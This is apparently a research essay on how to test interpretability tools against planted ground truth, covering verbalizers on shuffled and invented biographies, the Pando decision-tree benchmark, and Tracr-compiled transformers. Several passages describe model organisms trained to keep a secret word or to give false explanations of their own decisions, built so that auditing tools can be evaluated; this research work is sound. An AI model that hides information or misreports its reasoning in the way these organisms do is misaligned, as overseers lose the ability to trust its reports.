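Li and colleagues also checked LIT's answers for the shuffled Llama target against the original, unshuffled biographies, and 94% of the countries matched. The target had trained on texts in which Mohammad Aziz was French, but the verbalizer almost always gave the country that people would guess from the name. It did this less often, 72% of the time, for the target that had trained on the stereotyped biographies.

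The stereotype may not have come only from the verbalizer. The target began as an ordinary Llama model, and further training on shuffled biographies may not have erased its old association between the name and Pakistan, which LIT might have picked up from the activations. Either way, LIT failed to report the planted fact, so its answer would have misled anyone who relied on it to learn what the target had learned from the biographies.

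Even when the facts are shuffled, a model can sometimes guess correctly, because some answers are common whoever the person is. Patchscopes scored 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games with the shuffled set. It gets 32 attempts at each question, one for each of Llama's layers, and a model that names 32 board games will often include a popular one such as Scrabble. Li and colleagues imitated this by asking an ordinary Llama each question 32 times without giving it any activations. It scored 0.19 on both attributes, even though it was more likely to run past the length limit. Most of Patchscopes' score on these attributes can therefore be matched without access to the target.

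The invented version removes this second way to guess. A model that has never seen the word "zephyrball" will not name it as someone's favourite sport, however many attempts it gets. All the scores fell to zero. Patchscopes had one apparent success with Ministral, but this was an accidental match with part of a longer word.

Apart from the stereotyped version, these biographies are effectively a random lookup table, with six attributes for each of 72 people and no principle to find. FIND's exceptions are a little closer to structured knowledge, because an exception such as "except in South America" covers a whole group of cases.

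### Strange words or missing knowledge?

Verbalizers may also score zero on the invented set because words like "Zephyrball" and "Braiseroast" are hard to produce. A verbalizer would have to assemble each one from fragments it has rarely or never seen together, whereas "cricket" is a familiar word. If so, a verbalizer could read real knowledge out of a model quite well and still score zero here, and the zeros would not show that its earlier successes were guesses.

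There is some evidence against this. After training, the target could produce the invented words. When asked to complete sentences about these people, it got between 50% and 92% of the tokens right, depending on the attribute, while an untrained Llama got none. Some of the invented answers are made of ordinary words, such as "Valley Wine" for a drink and "Digital Flow" for a kind of music, and the verbalizers scored zero on drinks and music too. But the verbalizers had not trained on the biographies, and a model that can produce the words "valley" and "wine" can still assign a low probability to "Valley Wine" as an answer.

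The shuffled set uses familiar words such as France and skiing, so strange vocabulary can't explain LIT's near-total failure on it. This makes the shuffled scores better evidence than the more striking zeros.

Li and colleagues came close to separating the two explanations by training the verbalizer on the invented world. They extended the set to 200 people, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute. They trained the target on all 200 and the verbalizer on 160, then tested the verbalizer on the other 40. Patchscopes now averaged 0.35 and LIT 0.24. Taken alone, this seems to favour the vocabulary explanation, because the scores rose once the verbalizer had learned the words.

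In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Llama that had never seen the biographies. A verbalizer that relied on the target's knowledge should have scored about zero, but Patchscopes averaged 0.37 and LIT 0.27, slightly higher than with the target that knew the facts. The two experiments may not be fully comparable, since the paper describes the names in the second as ones the verbalizer knew. The vocabulary explanation could still be right about the original zeros, because the verbalizers gave correct answers once they had learned the words. But those answers were no more frequent when the target knew the facts, so they aren't evidence that the verbalizers read the target's knowledge.

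It's also unclear how much information about the attributes the activations contained. A model that has read only "My name is Gravos Brixuna" need not represent zephyrball in its activations. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict each attribute from the target's activations. Its accuracy averaged 0.25 on people it had not trained on. Guessing among ten equally common answers would score 0.10, so the activations may have held some of the information. But if some answers were more common than others, a probe could beat 0.10 just by favouring them.

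A cleaner control would use two targets. The designer trains both on the same names and the same invented words, but deals the attributes out separately for each. In one target Gravos Brixuna plays zephyrball, and in the other he plays prismcourt. The verbalizer learns all the words from biographies of other people, so that it can say them but doesn't know which belong to whom. The tester then scores its answers for each target against both answer keys and calculates

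accuracy on the target's own key − accuracy on the other target's key

A verbalizer that guesses cannot favour one key over the other, so this difference should average zero however well its guesses fit the vocabulary. If it scored 35% on both keys, it would be guessing, but if it scored 35% on the right key and 10% on the other, it would be getting information from the target. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that future work find inputs on which the two models disagree and check whether the target's activations change the verbalizer's answer.

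A difference of zero could still mean that the activations didn't contain the attributes. The tester would also need a probe that predicts the attributes from the activations better than guessing from their frequencies would. The fault would clearly lie with the verbalizer only if the probe succeeded and the verbalizer failed.

The designer could also change the names and the attributes one at a time. PersonaQA-Fantasy replaces both at once, so we can't tell from its scores which change lowered them. A person called Gravos Brixuna who comes from France and likes skiing would have a name without a stereotype and attributes that any verbalizer can express.

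### Verbalizers with broader training

Newer verbalizers have been trained on a wider range of tasks. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on about a million examples, with tasks that included answering questions about a model's hidden instructions and predicting the text before or after a set of activations. They report that these verbalizers, which they call activation oracles, can recover biographical facts that a target learned in later training and that do not appear in its prompt. PersonaQA tests this ability. Recovering facts that fit a person's name would be much weaker evidence of it than recovering shuffled or invented facts.

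Another of their experiments is harder to pass by guessing. It used 20 versions of a language model, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without ever saying it. An activation oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. If the models have different secret words and receive the same prompts, an oracle that ignored their activations would give the same mix of answers for all of them, so it would average at most one in 20, or 5%. The experiment works much like the two-target control, but with 20 targets, and the result suggests that the oracle read something from the activations. The task may also be easier than PersonaQA, because a model is more likely to represent its secret word while playing a guessing game than to represent a person's favourite sport after just reading their name.

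Guessing from the text is still one of the main obstacles to evaluating these systems, according to Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They cut passages of a model's step-by-step reasoning in two and had another language model write a question about the second part of each. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Training on these questions improved the oracles, though they still often made things up.

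Bauer and colleagues also found that they could filter out many of the errors simply by asking the same question ten times and keeping the answer only if at least eight replies agreed. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded about four-fifths of the cases. The filter works well against errors that vary between attempts, but it would not catch a stereotype, because a verbalizer that infers Mohammad Aziz's country from his name may well output "Pakistan" all ten times.

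## Random decision trees trained into language models

The invented biographies prevented guessing but gave the analyst no rule to find. *Pando* instead trains language models to follow short rules about familiar things, such as a car's price and mileage. Each rule is a decision tree, a series of tests on the input in which each result determines either the next test or the final answer, yes or no.

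### How the generator draws a tree

The benchmark has three scenarios: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a request to an AI system violates a policy. Each describes its cases with ten named fields. For cars, brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition have two possible values each, while year, horsepower, miles per gallon, seats and price are numbers. The generator then works like this:

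1. Take a depth d, from 1 to 4.
2. Draw d of the ten fields at random, without replacement.
3. Build a complete tree, in which every path from the first question to a verdict asks about each of the d fields once. Different branches may ask in different orders.
4. Make each split roughly even, with one value on each side for a two-valued field and a threshold near the median for a number.
5. Label the 2ᵈ endpoints, called leaves, yes or no at random, but keep the overall share of yes answers between 40% and 60%.

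One of the released models recommends only cars from 2010 or earlier, another recommends only used cars, and a third seems to recommend only cars that do 32 miles per gallon or less. Someone who knows about cars would instead expect recommendations to favour newer and more economical ones. The opposite rules were just as likely, because the limits of 40% and 60% are symmetric, so swapping yes and no at every leaf turns any tree into one the generator was equally likely to draw. Before the analyst sees an example, yes and no are therefore equally probable for any car, and prediction accuracy is 50% however much the analyst knows about cars.

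Guessing the fields is harder. A blind guess has a 1 in 45 chance of naming the right ones at depth 2, 1 in 120 at depth 3, and 1 in 210 at depth 4. The chance at depth 3 is the same as for the lookup tables that read three inputs out of ten.

Common sense doesn't help analysts guess a random rule, and it could hinder them somewhat. *Pando* shows analysts the real field names and does not tell them that the rule is random, so an analyst who finds "buy only old cars" implausible may need more evidence to accept it. Repeating the test with fields named A to J would measure this effect.

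### Trees that need only one field

The depth of a tree can overstate how complicated its rule is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 of the car-buying models, 20 at each depth. For 10 of the 20 depth-2 models, a rule using a single field gave the right answer on all 100 test inputs. The same was true of 2 of the 20 depth-3 models and none of the depth-4 models.

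The balance limits explain most of this. A depth-2 tree with even splits has four leaves, each covering a quarter of the inputs, so exactly two leaves must output yes. Of the six ways to choose them, two depend only on the first field, two only on the second, and two on whether the answers to the two questions differ. Up to two-thirds of depth-2 trees therefore depend on only one field. The share is lower in practice because a numerical field can have different thresholds in different branches. At depth 3, exactly four of the eight leaves must output yes, and only six of the 70 ways to choose them depend on a single field.

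*Pando* therefore wrongly describes each rule as depending on exactly d fields. The error mostly doesn't affect its scoring, because the designers tested which fields mattered by changing each one 10,000 times and checking whether the output changed.

Counting both the collapsed trees and the depth-1 models, 32 of the 80 car-buying rules (40%) need only one field. An analyst who knows this but not a model's depth does best to guess a single field, and will name exactly the right set about 4% of the time.

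### Training the models

The designers trained 20 models for each combination of depth, scenario and type of explanation, 720 in total. They started each one from Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a small language model from Google, and used LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small set of adjustments to them. They trained each model on 100,000 cases, worded with about 1,000 sentence templates so that it couldn't rely on the phrasing. The test used a format that had not appeared in training.

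The designers discarded and replaced any model that got less than 95% of 2,000 validation cases right. About nine in ten models passed. Errors by the models that passed don't distort the test, because it scores the analyst against the model's actual answers, not against the tree.

One third of the models learned only to answer yes or no. Another third also learned to give a true explanation, such as "yes, because logging = Off". The rest still answered according to the first tree but learned to give a false explanation, taken from a second tree that used none of the same fields, so they imitate a model whose account of itself cannot be trusted.

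### Ten examples, with and without a tool

The analyst, GPT-5.1, sees a model's answers to ten random inputs and writes down a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to the other 90 inputs. In some cases, the analyst also receives the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten inputs.

Ten yes-or-no answers provide at most ten bits of information. At depth 2, choosing the fields and labelling the leaves takes about 8 bits, which leaves about 2 for the thresholds. At depth 3, the same choices take about 13 bits, before counting thresholds. Even a perfect reasoner therefore could not determine the rule from the examples, so a tool that revealed the relevant fields would be useful.

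The simplest tool in the comparison uses gradients. It measures how much a tiny change in the model's numerical representation of each word would shift its output towards yes or no, then adds up the results for the words in each field. Relevance patching (RelP) modifies this calculation as it works back through the network. The logit lens translates the activity of intermediate layers into the words the model would predict if processing stopped there. A sparse autoencoder separates that activity into many features, which come with automatically written descriptions such as "car brands and models". Circuit tracing maps how features influence each other as the model produces its answer.

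For models trained without explanations, *Pando* reports these held-out accuracies, in per cent:

| Given besides ten examples | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 75.0 |
| Gradients | 96.6 | 87.7 | 68.5 | 58.6 | 77.9 |
| Relevance patching | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 | 79.7 |
| Logit lens | 94.6 | 82.8 | 64.6 | 56.6 | 74.6 |
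| Sparse autoencoder | 94.1 | 81.3 | 65.9 | 58.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 92.3 | 79.2 | 65.0 | 57.2 | 73.3 |

The averages have a margin of about two points either way, at 90% confidence. Differences between analysts are less uncertain than this margin suggests, because all the analysts worked on the same models and examples. Relevance patching was also ahead by 6.4 points on the models with true explanations and by 3.7 points on those with false ones. The gains from gradient methods look real but small, and there is no sign of a reliable gain from sparse autoencoders or circuit tracing.

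Relevance patching helped much more with finding the relevant fields. The researchers scored this with F1, which combines the share of named fields that are relevant with the share of relevant fields that the analyst names. Relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. At depth 4, F1 rose by nearly 23 points, while accuracy rose by less than four.

One reason is that an analyst who knows every field and threshold in a tree still has to learn the verdict at each leaf. A depth-4 tree has 16 leaves, and ten random examples leave about 52% of the inputs in leaves with no example. The analyst would have to guess on those inputs, and would average only about 74% accuracy, compared with 87% at depth 3. Low accuracy on the deepest trees is therefore partly due to having only ten examples, and not only to a failure of the tools.

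Asking the model to explain itself worked well when it had learned to give true explanations. The researchers started its reply with the known answer and the word "because", then let it continue for ten tokens. This gave 81.8% with true explanations, compared with 79.4% for relevance patching. With false ones, it gave 73.1%, slightly worse than no explanation.

*Pando* also proves a limit on what a tool can add. Let I be the information, in natural units (1 bit is about 0.69), that the tool's output provides about the model's answer to a new input, beyond what the analyst could get from the examples and any explanation. Then the best possible analyst gains at most

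√(I / 2)

in accuracy. If the tool adds no information, the gain is zero. The limit is loose, since a tenth of a bit would already allow a gain of up to 19 percentage points. It also applies only to analysts who make the best possible use of what they have. A real analyst could improve without any new information, simply by reasoning better about the ten examples.

### Which field, or whether the rule uses it

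To find out why some tools failed despite having access to the model's internals, the researchers turned each tool's output into an importance score for each of the five two-valued fields in the car scenario. They then examined what made the scores vary. A score might depend on which field it was for, so that "condition" always scored high and "colour" always scored low. It might depend on the field's value, such as new or used. Or it might be higher when the planted rule used the field, which is what an analyst wants to know.

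For relevance patching, the field's identity explained only 3% of the variation in the scores, its value added another 2%, and whether the rule used the field added 56%. For plain gradients, whether the rule used the field added 19%. The logit lens showed the opposite pattern, with 47% due to the field's identity and only 2% due to whether the rule used it.

Under one way of ranking sparse-autoencoder features, descriptions mentioning "condition" came up about 123 times when the rule used the car's condition and 110 times when it didn't. Descriptions mentioning colour didn't come up in either case. An analyst who trusted these counts would conclude that the rule used condition but not colour, whatever the planted rule was.

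Because the rules are randomly generated, every field is in some rules and absent from others, so a tool that always highlights the same fields can't appear to succeed on average. If the designer had written a single sensible rule about price, a tool that always pointed to price would have looked excellent. This is the same kind of error as the stereotyped answers about people's countries of origin, except that here the bias comes from how a tool responds to field names.

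A second check covered all ten fields. It measured how often a field scores higher in a case where the rule uses it than in a case where it doesn't. Chance would give 50%. Relevance patching averaged 90% and gradients 85%, while the sparse-autoencoder scores were 50% or 51%.

These results are stronger evidence against feature descriptions than against the features themselves. The researchers scored sparse autoencoders by counting features whose descriptions named a field. A feature could track the planted rule perfectly but not be counted because its description was about "legal or structured standards", as one description was. Circuit tracing was not part of the variance analysis, and its output was so long that the researchers had to filter and shorten it before GPT-5.1 could read it. Circuit tracing's poor accuracy could therefore come from how they presented the information.

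### An analyst that knows the generator

*Pando* includes another baseline, tree-vote, which generates 200,000 random trees, 50,000 at each depth, and discards every tree that disagrees with any of the ten examples. The remaining trees then vote on each new input. This baseline doesn't inspect the model's internals or use a language model to make its predictions.

Tree-vote averaged 77.1%, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.1 on the same ten examples. Tree-vote uses no knowledge of cars, so replacing words like "price" and "Toyota" with nonsense would not affect its results. It does use the fact that the rule is a tree of depth 1 to 4, which was more useful in this test than GPT-5.1's general knowledge.

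A tree unrelated to the planted rule has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten examples, so around 200 of the 200,000 trees match by luck. If the planted rule is "yes if the car is used", more than a thousand of the depth-1 trees will be exact copies of it and will easily outvote those 200. This is why tree-vote reached 97.3% accuracy at depth 1, the best of any method at that depth. A particular depth-3 tree would turn up at most about six times in 50,000 draws and would be outvoted by the trees that match by luck, so accuracy at that depth was only 66.2%.

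The tools' advantage is smaller against tree-vote than against the language model alone. On models without explanations, relevance patching beat the language model alone by 4.7 points but beat tree-vote by only 2.6. On models with false explanations, relevance patching scored 78.7% and tree-vote 78.5%. Plain gradients were less than a point ahead of tree-vote on models without explanations and about a point behind on models with false ones. Knowing how the designers made the rules, without looking inside the model, was therefore enough to get a little under half of relevance patching's accuracy gain on models without explanations, and nearly all of it on models with false ones.

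Relevance patching keeps a clearer lead in finding the fields, with an F1 of 78.4% against 68.0%. The comparison is also slightly unfair to relevance patching, because the language model using it was not told that the rule was a tree. A better test would give the same analyst both kinds of information, for example by weighting tree-vote toward trees whose fields scored high on relevance patching.

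An experiment in automated research came close to this. The researchers asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to improve the analyst, and it tried 78 versions over about 25 hours. The final version scored 82.7% on car-buying models without explanations, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching, and made smaller gains elsewhere. Claude Code didn't find a new source of information inside the models. Two of its more useful ideas were to list simple one-field rules that fit the examples well and to tell GPT-5.1 to "start simple" with one or two fields.

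Both ideas suit this generator because it produces so many one-field rules, but they can also backfire. In one depth-3 case, the rule used colour, horsepower and drivetrain, and GPT-5.1 stopped after finding colour and drivetrain. When people or programs tune a method on a single generator, some apparent progress in interpretability may be knowledge of that generator. Testing the method on trees from a different generator would help distinguish the two. All three scenarios use the same generator, so testing on a different scenario would not help.

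An analyst can score high accuracy without finding the rule. Wang and colleagues ran the relevance-patching analyst five times on a depth-3 model whose rule used miles per gallon, interior and horsepower, and all five answers were wrong. Three relied mainly on interior and price, and one of those still predicted 87% of the held-out outputs. Another was an odd-number rule much like parity, and predicted 47%.

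### Unnatural rules and damaged models

*Pando* defends its artificial rules as an easy case, but that argument holds only if training does not damage the model. A tool might fail because the rule is hard to find, or because training caused damage that a normally trained model would never show.

Wang and colleagues measured the damage in 80 car-buying models that had learned only to answer yes or no. On a standard test of conversation, the models kept 85.7% of the original Gemma's score. To measure how natural their reasoning was, the researchers gave another language model solutions to school maths problems, which had nothing to do with cars, and asked it whether the original or the retrained model had written each one. This judge was right about 77% of the time. That gave the retrained models a score of 46.7%, on a scale where 100% means the judge did no better than chance and 0% means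 it was always right.

They then retrained Gemma on the same 80 rules with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. The original training had shown it only the correct answer. The new models followed their rules just as accurately, but kept 92% to 95% of the original conversation score at each depth, and the judge was right only 53% to 58% of the time. Much of the damage therefore came from the training method rather than the strangeness of the rules.

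The damage also affected at least one tool, the logit lens. Wang and colleagues compared each model with its retrained version and measured the change in the analyst's accuracy. After allowing for tree depth, changes in four measures of model quality together explained 25% of the variation in how much accuracy with the logit lens changed. This accuracy tended to improve most where conversation and general knowledge recovered most, while natural reasoning did not contribute to the link. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show that retraining improved results with the logit lens on average. The researchers found no clear link for sparse autoencoders.

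Comparing each model with its own retrained version was important because comparing different models with each other was misleading. Among the original 80 models, those with better general abilities were easier for almost every analyst to work out, because simple rules are easier to recover and also do less damage when a model learns them. The models' condition could not have been the cause, since the same pattern held for the analyst that saw only the ten examples and never used the model's internals. The relationship disappeared once Wang and colleagues allowed for how well a single field could imitate each rule.

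Wang and colleagues' measurements also weaken one of *Pando*'s own checks. *Pando* mixed ordinary text into the training to try to preserve the model's normal internal activity, so that sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing would work better, but neither improved. In the few mixed-data models that Wang and colleagues tested, the damage was worse. Models trained partly on web text lost more than a third of their conversation score, and the judge recognised their reasoning at least 96% of the time. Because the mixing did not repair the models, the check can't rule out damage as a reason for the tools' poor results.

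Less damaged models can be easier or harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues also trained models to make biased medical decisions and examined 163 of them. Among models with a racial bias, a relative of the logit lens recovered more information about the bias from those with more medical knowledge. Among models with a gender bias, it recovered less from those with better conversation scores. Test designers should therefore measure a model's condition rather than assume that damage always makes a tool look worse.

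For planting new rules, Wang and colleagues recommend DPO and advise against mixing in chat data without a specific reason. They also suggest scaling down the learned adjustments to bring the model closer to the original. In one medical model, the planted behaviour remained about as frequent when the adjustments were reduced to 80% of full strength.

Better training would not make the rules more natural. A depth-3 tree has eight arbitrary outputs and can combine unrelated fields, such as a car's colour and its horsepower. *Pando* also includes every relevant field in the input, so the analyst only has to find which of ten labelled facts the model uses. A capable model may rely on concepts that are absent from the input and have no name yet, and finding those would be a different task.

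## Random programs compiled into transformers

*Pando*'s designers knew which tree each model followed but not how the model computed its answers, so they could not check an analyst's account of the mechanism. A compiler solves this problem by turning a program the designer has written into a transformer's weights, so the designer knows what every component does.

### A programming language for transformers

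A transformer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and feed-forward layers, which change the activations at each position separately. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match these two kinds of component.

Operations that act on each position separately, such as doubling a value, correspond to feed-forward layers. An attention head corresponds to two operations, select and aggregate. Select compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet some condition, such as holding the same token. Aggregate averages the values at the marked positions. Another operation, selector_width, counts the marks. RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

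Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns RASP programs into working transformers. One of their examples calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line writes 1 wherever the token is x and 0 elsewhere. The second marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the 1s and 0s over the marked positions. On the input "x a c x", this gives:

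| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions averaged | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled transformer carries 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. One feed-forward layer calculates is_x, and one attention head averages it to get frac_prevs. The model's other two layers do nothing.

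Each variable in a compiled model has its own place in the network, and most of the weights are zero. This structure makes the answer key exact but the test easy, so Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum standard for an interpretability tool.

### Drawing programs at random

People write RASP slowly, and they tend to write programs with a recognisable purpose. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated programs at random instead. Their generator keeps a pool of available values, which at first contains only the input tokens and their positions. It then repeats these steps:

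1. Choose one of five operations: select, aggregate, selector_width, an operation that changes one value at each position, or an operation that combines two. The more often an operation appears in a collection of handwritten programs, the more likely the generator is to choose it.
2. Fill each of the operation's inputs with a random value of the right type from the pool. Any small function it needs, such as a comparison, comes from a separate list.
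3. If the pool has nothing suitable, try another operation. If no operation fits, start the program again.
4. Add the result to the pool.

Once the pool is large enough, the generator starts removing values as it uses them. Most operations take several inputs and return one output, so the pool shrinks to a single value, the program's output. The generator then discards programs that Tracr can't compile correctly, that take too long to compile, or that exceed 15 lines. Thurnherr and Riesen produced about 533,000 programs of five to 12 lines this way.

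A random program generator might produce a program that counts how many tokens are smaller than the current position number, then subtracts the position number if the count is odd. Common sense doesn't help in guessing this rule. Unlike a random lookup table, the rule is short enough to count as structured knowledge, even though its steps are combined arbitrarily.

An analyst who knows how the programs are generated may still be able to guess what one does without examining the transformer. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% were exact copies. Thurnherr and Riesen don't report how common the most common function was, so we can't tell how often the best blind guess would be right. If the matches were all within the sample, the chance could be as low as about 1 in 11,000, which would happen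 if all functions were equally likely. But the same 60% could come from a single trivial function that made up more than half of all programs, and guessing that function would then be right more than half the time.

### Reading the program back from the weights

Thurnherr and Riesen used their programs to train a decompiler, a transformer that takes another transformer's weights and writes the RASP program they were compiled from. They tested it on 1,000 new programs from the same generator. It reproduced 26% of them exactly, and 73% of its programs did the same thing as the original. When the researchers supplied the correct program up to each token and asked only for the next one, exact matches rose to 30%, but equivalent programs fell to 41%. They suggest that the decompiler does better when it builds on its own earlier output and can stay consistent with it.

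In nearly half the cases, the decompiler wrote a different program with the same behaviour. Some of these differences are harmless. For example, one of its programs took the absolute value of a count where the original replaced negative numbers with zero, and a count is never negative. But programs can also give the same outputs by different methods, so 73% may overstate how often the decompiler recovered the mechanism.

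Another reported measure, the share of tokens the decompiler gets right when given the correct earlier tokens, is easier to score well on by guessing. The decompiler scored at least 68% on every test program. Each line has four tokens, one for the operation and three for its inputs, with blanks where the operation needs fewer inputs. A selector_width line always ends with two blanks, so a decompiler given the operation's name can fill them in without using the weights. Training a second decompiler on the same programs paired with the wrong weights would provide a baseline for how well it can score from patterns in the programs alone.

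Some of the decompiler's success may come from knowledge of the generator, as with the analyst that Claude Code tuned on *Pando*. Earlier research on program synthesis, which trains models to write programs from examples of what the programs should do, suggests that this knowledge can matter a great deal. In *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019) studied a model that writes programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. The model is given five pairs of grids, each showing the grid before and after the program runs, and writes a program that should also work on a sixth pair.

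On test data generated the same way as its training data, the model was right 73.5% of the time. Shin and colleagues then kept the test programs but drew new grids, spreading features such as the numbers of walls and markers much more evenly, and accuracy fell to 27.9%. The model also got only 16% of one-action programs right. These are about as simple as a program can be, but the training data contained no programs with fewer than two actions.

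Shin and colleagues corrected such imbalances by discarding samples with common features more often than samples with rare ones. They keep each sample with probability

(p_min + ε) / (p + ε)

where p is how common the sample's value of some feature is, and p_min is how common the rarest value is. Suppose 80% of programs are short and 20% are long. With ε set to zero, the filter keeps every long program and a quarter of the short ones, leaving equal numbers. A larger ε makes the process faster but the result less even.

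Training on more even grids improved accuracy on some unusual inputs, from 0.04% to 69% on one set of grids crowded with markers. The benefit was less clear on 36 Karel exercises that people had written for students. The retrained model solved seven and the original solved four, but when Shin and colleagues also varied the number of examples shown during training, the models solved 11 and 12 respectively. Most of the improvement on realistic problems therefore came from varying the number of examples.

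The filter also works better in some languages than in others. *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) reports that it removed at least 93% of the measured unevenness in two features of Karel grids, but only about 11% in another language, where many inputs are invalid for a given program. RASP programs accept sequences of any length, so RASP may be closer to Karel in this respect. A designer could use the filter to remove some of the functions that a RASP generator produces too often. Testing the decompiler on programs that people wrote would be a more direct check.

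### Programs with a recognisable purpose

Thurnherr himself later criticised random programs, arguing with Scheurer in *TracrBench* (2024) that recombining a few basic operations often gives models that are hard to decipher and don't correspond to realistic algorithms.

The first part of the objection matters more when the analyst has to explain the program in words than when a computer compares the recovered program with the original, which it can do whether or not anyone understands either. Thurnherr and Riesen admit that a person can need several minutes to work out what one of their short programs does. The second part is more serious, because a tool that can recover arbitrary combinations of operations may not be good at recovering the algorithms that networks learn.

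*TracrBench* instead contains 121 programs for tasks that make sense to people, such as replacing each item in a list with 0 or 1 according to whether its position is even or odd. The researchers picked most of the tasks from suggestions by language models. GPT-4 wrote 49 of the programs correctly, and the researchers wrote the other 72 by hand. Each program had to compile and give the right output on 1,000 test inputs, both as RASP code and as a transformer.

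These programs have a clearer purpose, but their compiled weights are as unnatural as any other Tracr model's. Training can make the weights more natural, but it can also change the mechanism. Lindner and colleagues trained a compiled sorting model to store its variables in fewer dimensions. The model still sorted almost perfectly, but it represented each token's destination differently, so the original program no longer described exactly how the model worked.

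In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train new networks to follow the planned mechanism. They run the compiled model and the new network on the same input, then replace the activity of a component in the compiled model, and of its counterpart in the new network, with the activity each had on a second input. They train the new network to match the compiled model's output after each swap. An earlier version of the method used only this training, and components outside the planned circuit still influenced the answers. Gupta and colleagues also swap the activity of those components and penalise any change in the output.

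*InterpBench* has 86 models. GPT-4 wrote the programs for 26 of them, 59 use programs from *TracrBench*, and the last implements a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. In the example Gupta and colleagues show, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained transformer. Methods that search for circuits also behaved more as they do on ordinary models.

The models' mechanism is still not quite certain. When the researchers set components outside the circuits to zero instead of swapping their activity, some outputs changed. They note that the circuits may therefore not fully describe how the models work, although many researchers consider the zeroing test unreliable. Training also left the models with very small gradients, which may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. As with *Pando*'s damaged models, the way a designer plants a rule can make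 a tool look worse than it is.

Each *InterpBench* model is also very small and does only one task. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) describes a way to train RASP algorithms into an existing language model, which would hide the planted program among the model's other behaviors.

### Can a language model guess the programs it can write?

Gupta and colleagues used their benchmark to compare automatic methods for finding which components belong to a circuit. These methods contain no information about sorting or counting, so they can't predict the program. They also can't predict its location, because the researchers randomly chose which attention heads in a layer would implement it.

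A language model that has to explain the circuit, however, might be able to guess the task. Most of the *TracrBench* tasks began as a language model's suggestions, including many whose programs people wrote by hand, so another language model asked to list simple operations on sequences might well suggest the same ones. Both benchmarks have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on them.

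Neither benchmark measured how often a language model can guess the planted program without seeing the network. The closest figure comes from *TracrBench*, where GPT-4 Turbo received a description of each task and 20 example programs, and had up to five attempts. It wrote working programs for 57 of 101 tasks (56%), compared with 96% when it could use Python. Current models would probably do better. However, the test measured how well a model can write a program for a known task, and any working program counted, even if it differed from the one in the benchmark. The figure could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often a model would guess the planted program, depending on how much the analyst knows about the task and how strict the scoring is.

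*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) gives AI agents the components of *InterpBench* circuits and has them work out what each one does. Guessing is a practical problem here because the benchmark includes a description of each task and five examples of its inputs and outputs. Anyone told that a model calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are x could guess that one component marks the x's and another averages the marks, and both guesses would be right for the program traced above. Such a test therefore needs a prior-only baseline.

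A designer can make this kind of guess much less useful by choosing a task that several sensible programs can solve. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and the other two count, using the fact that a list with no duplicates must contain every number. Sun and Toneva then trained 100 networks for each program with Gupta and colleagues' method, all at least 96% accurate.

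If the designer picks one of the six programs at random, an analyst who knows the task and has the list of programs has a 1 in 6 chance of guessing which one the network uses. With five such tasks, the chance of guessing all five is 1 in 7,776. Every program gives the same answers, so examples of the network's answers don't help unless its occasional mistakes reveal the program. The analyst has to look at the network's internal activity, which differs between programs. Sun and Toneva compared this activity using a score that is high when two networks appear to use the same program. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

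### Programs found in ordinary transformers

Programs that people find sensible may differ from the ones that networks learn. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this, because it recovers programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way.

The researchers first rewrite a network as a program in a version of RASP that allows weighted averages. The rewriting is exact under a simplifying assumption about how the network rescales its activity. A four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string became a program of more than 16 million lines. The researchers then remove parts that have little effect on the output and replace complicated operations with simple ones where they can. The result counts as a success if it gives the same answers as the network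 on at least 90% of inputs. A three-line program met this standard for the most-frequent-character network.

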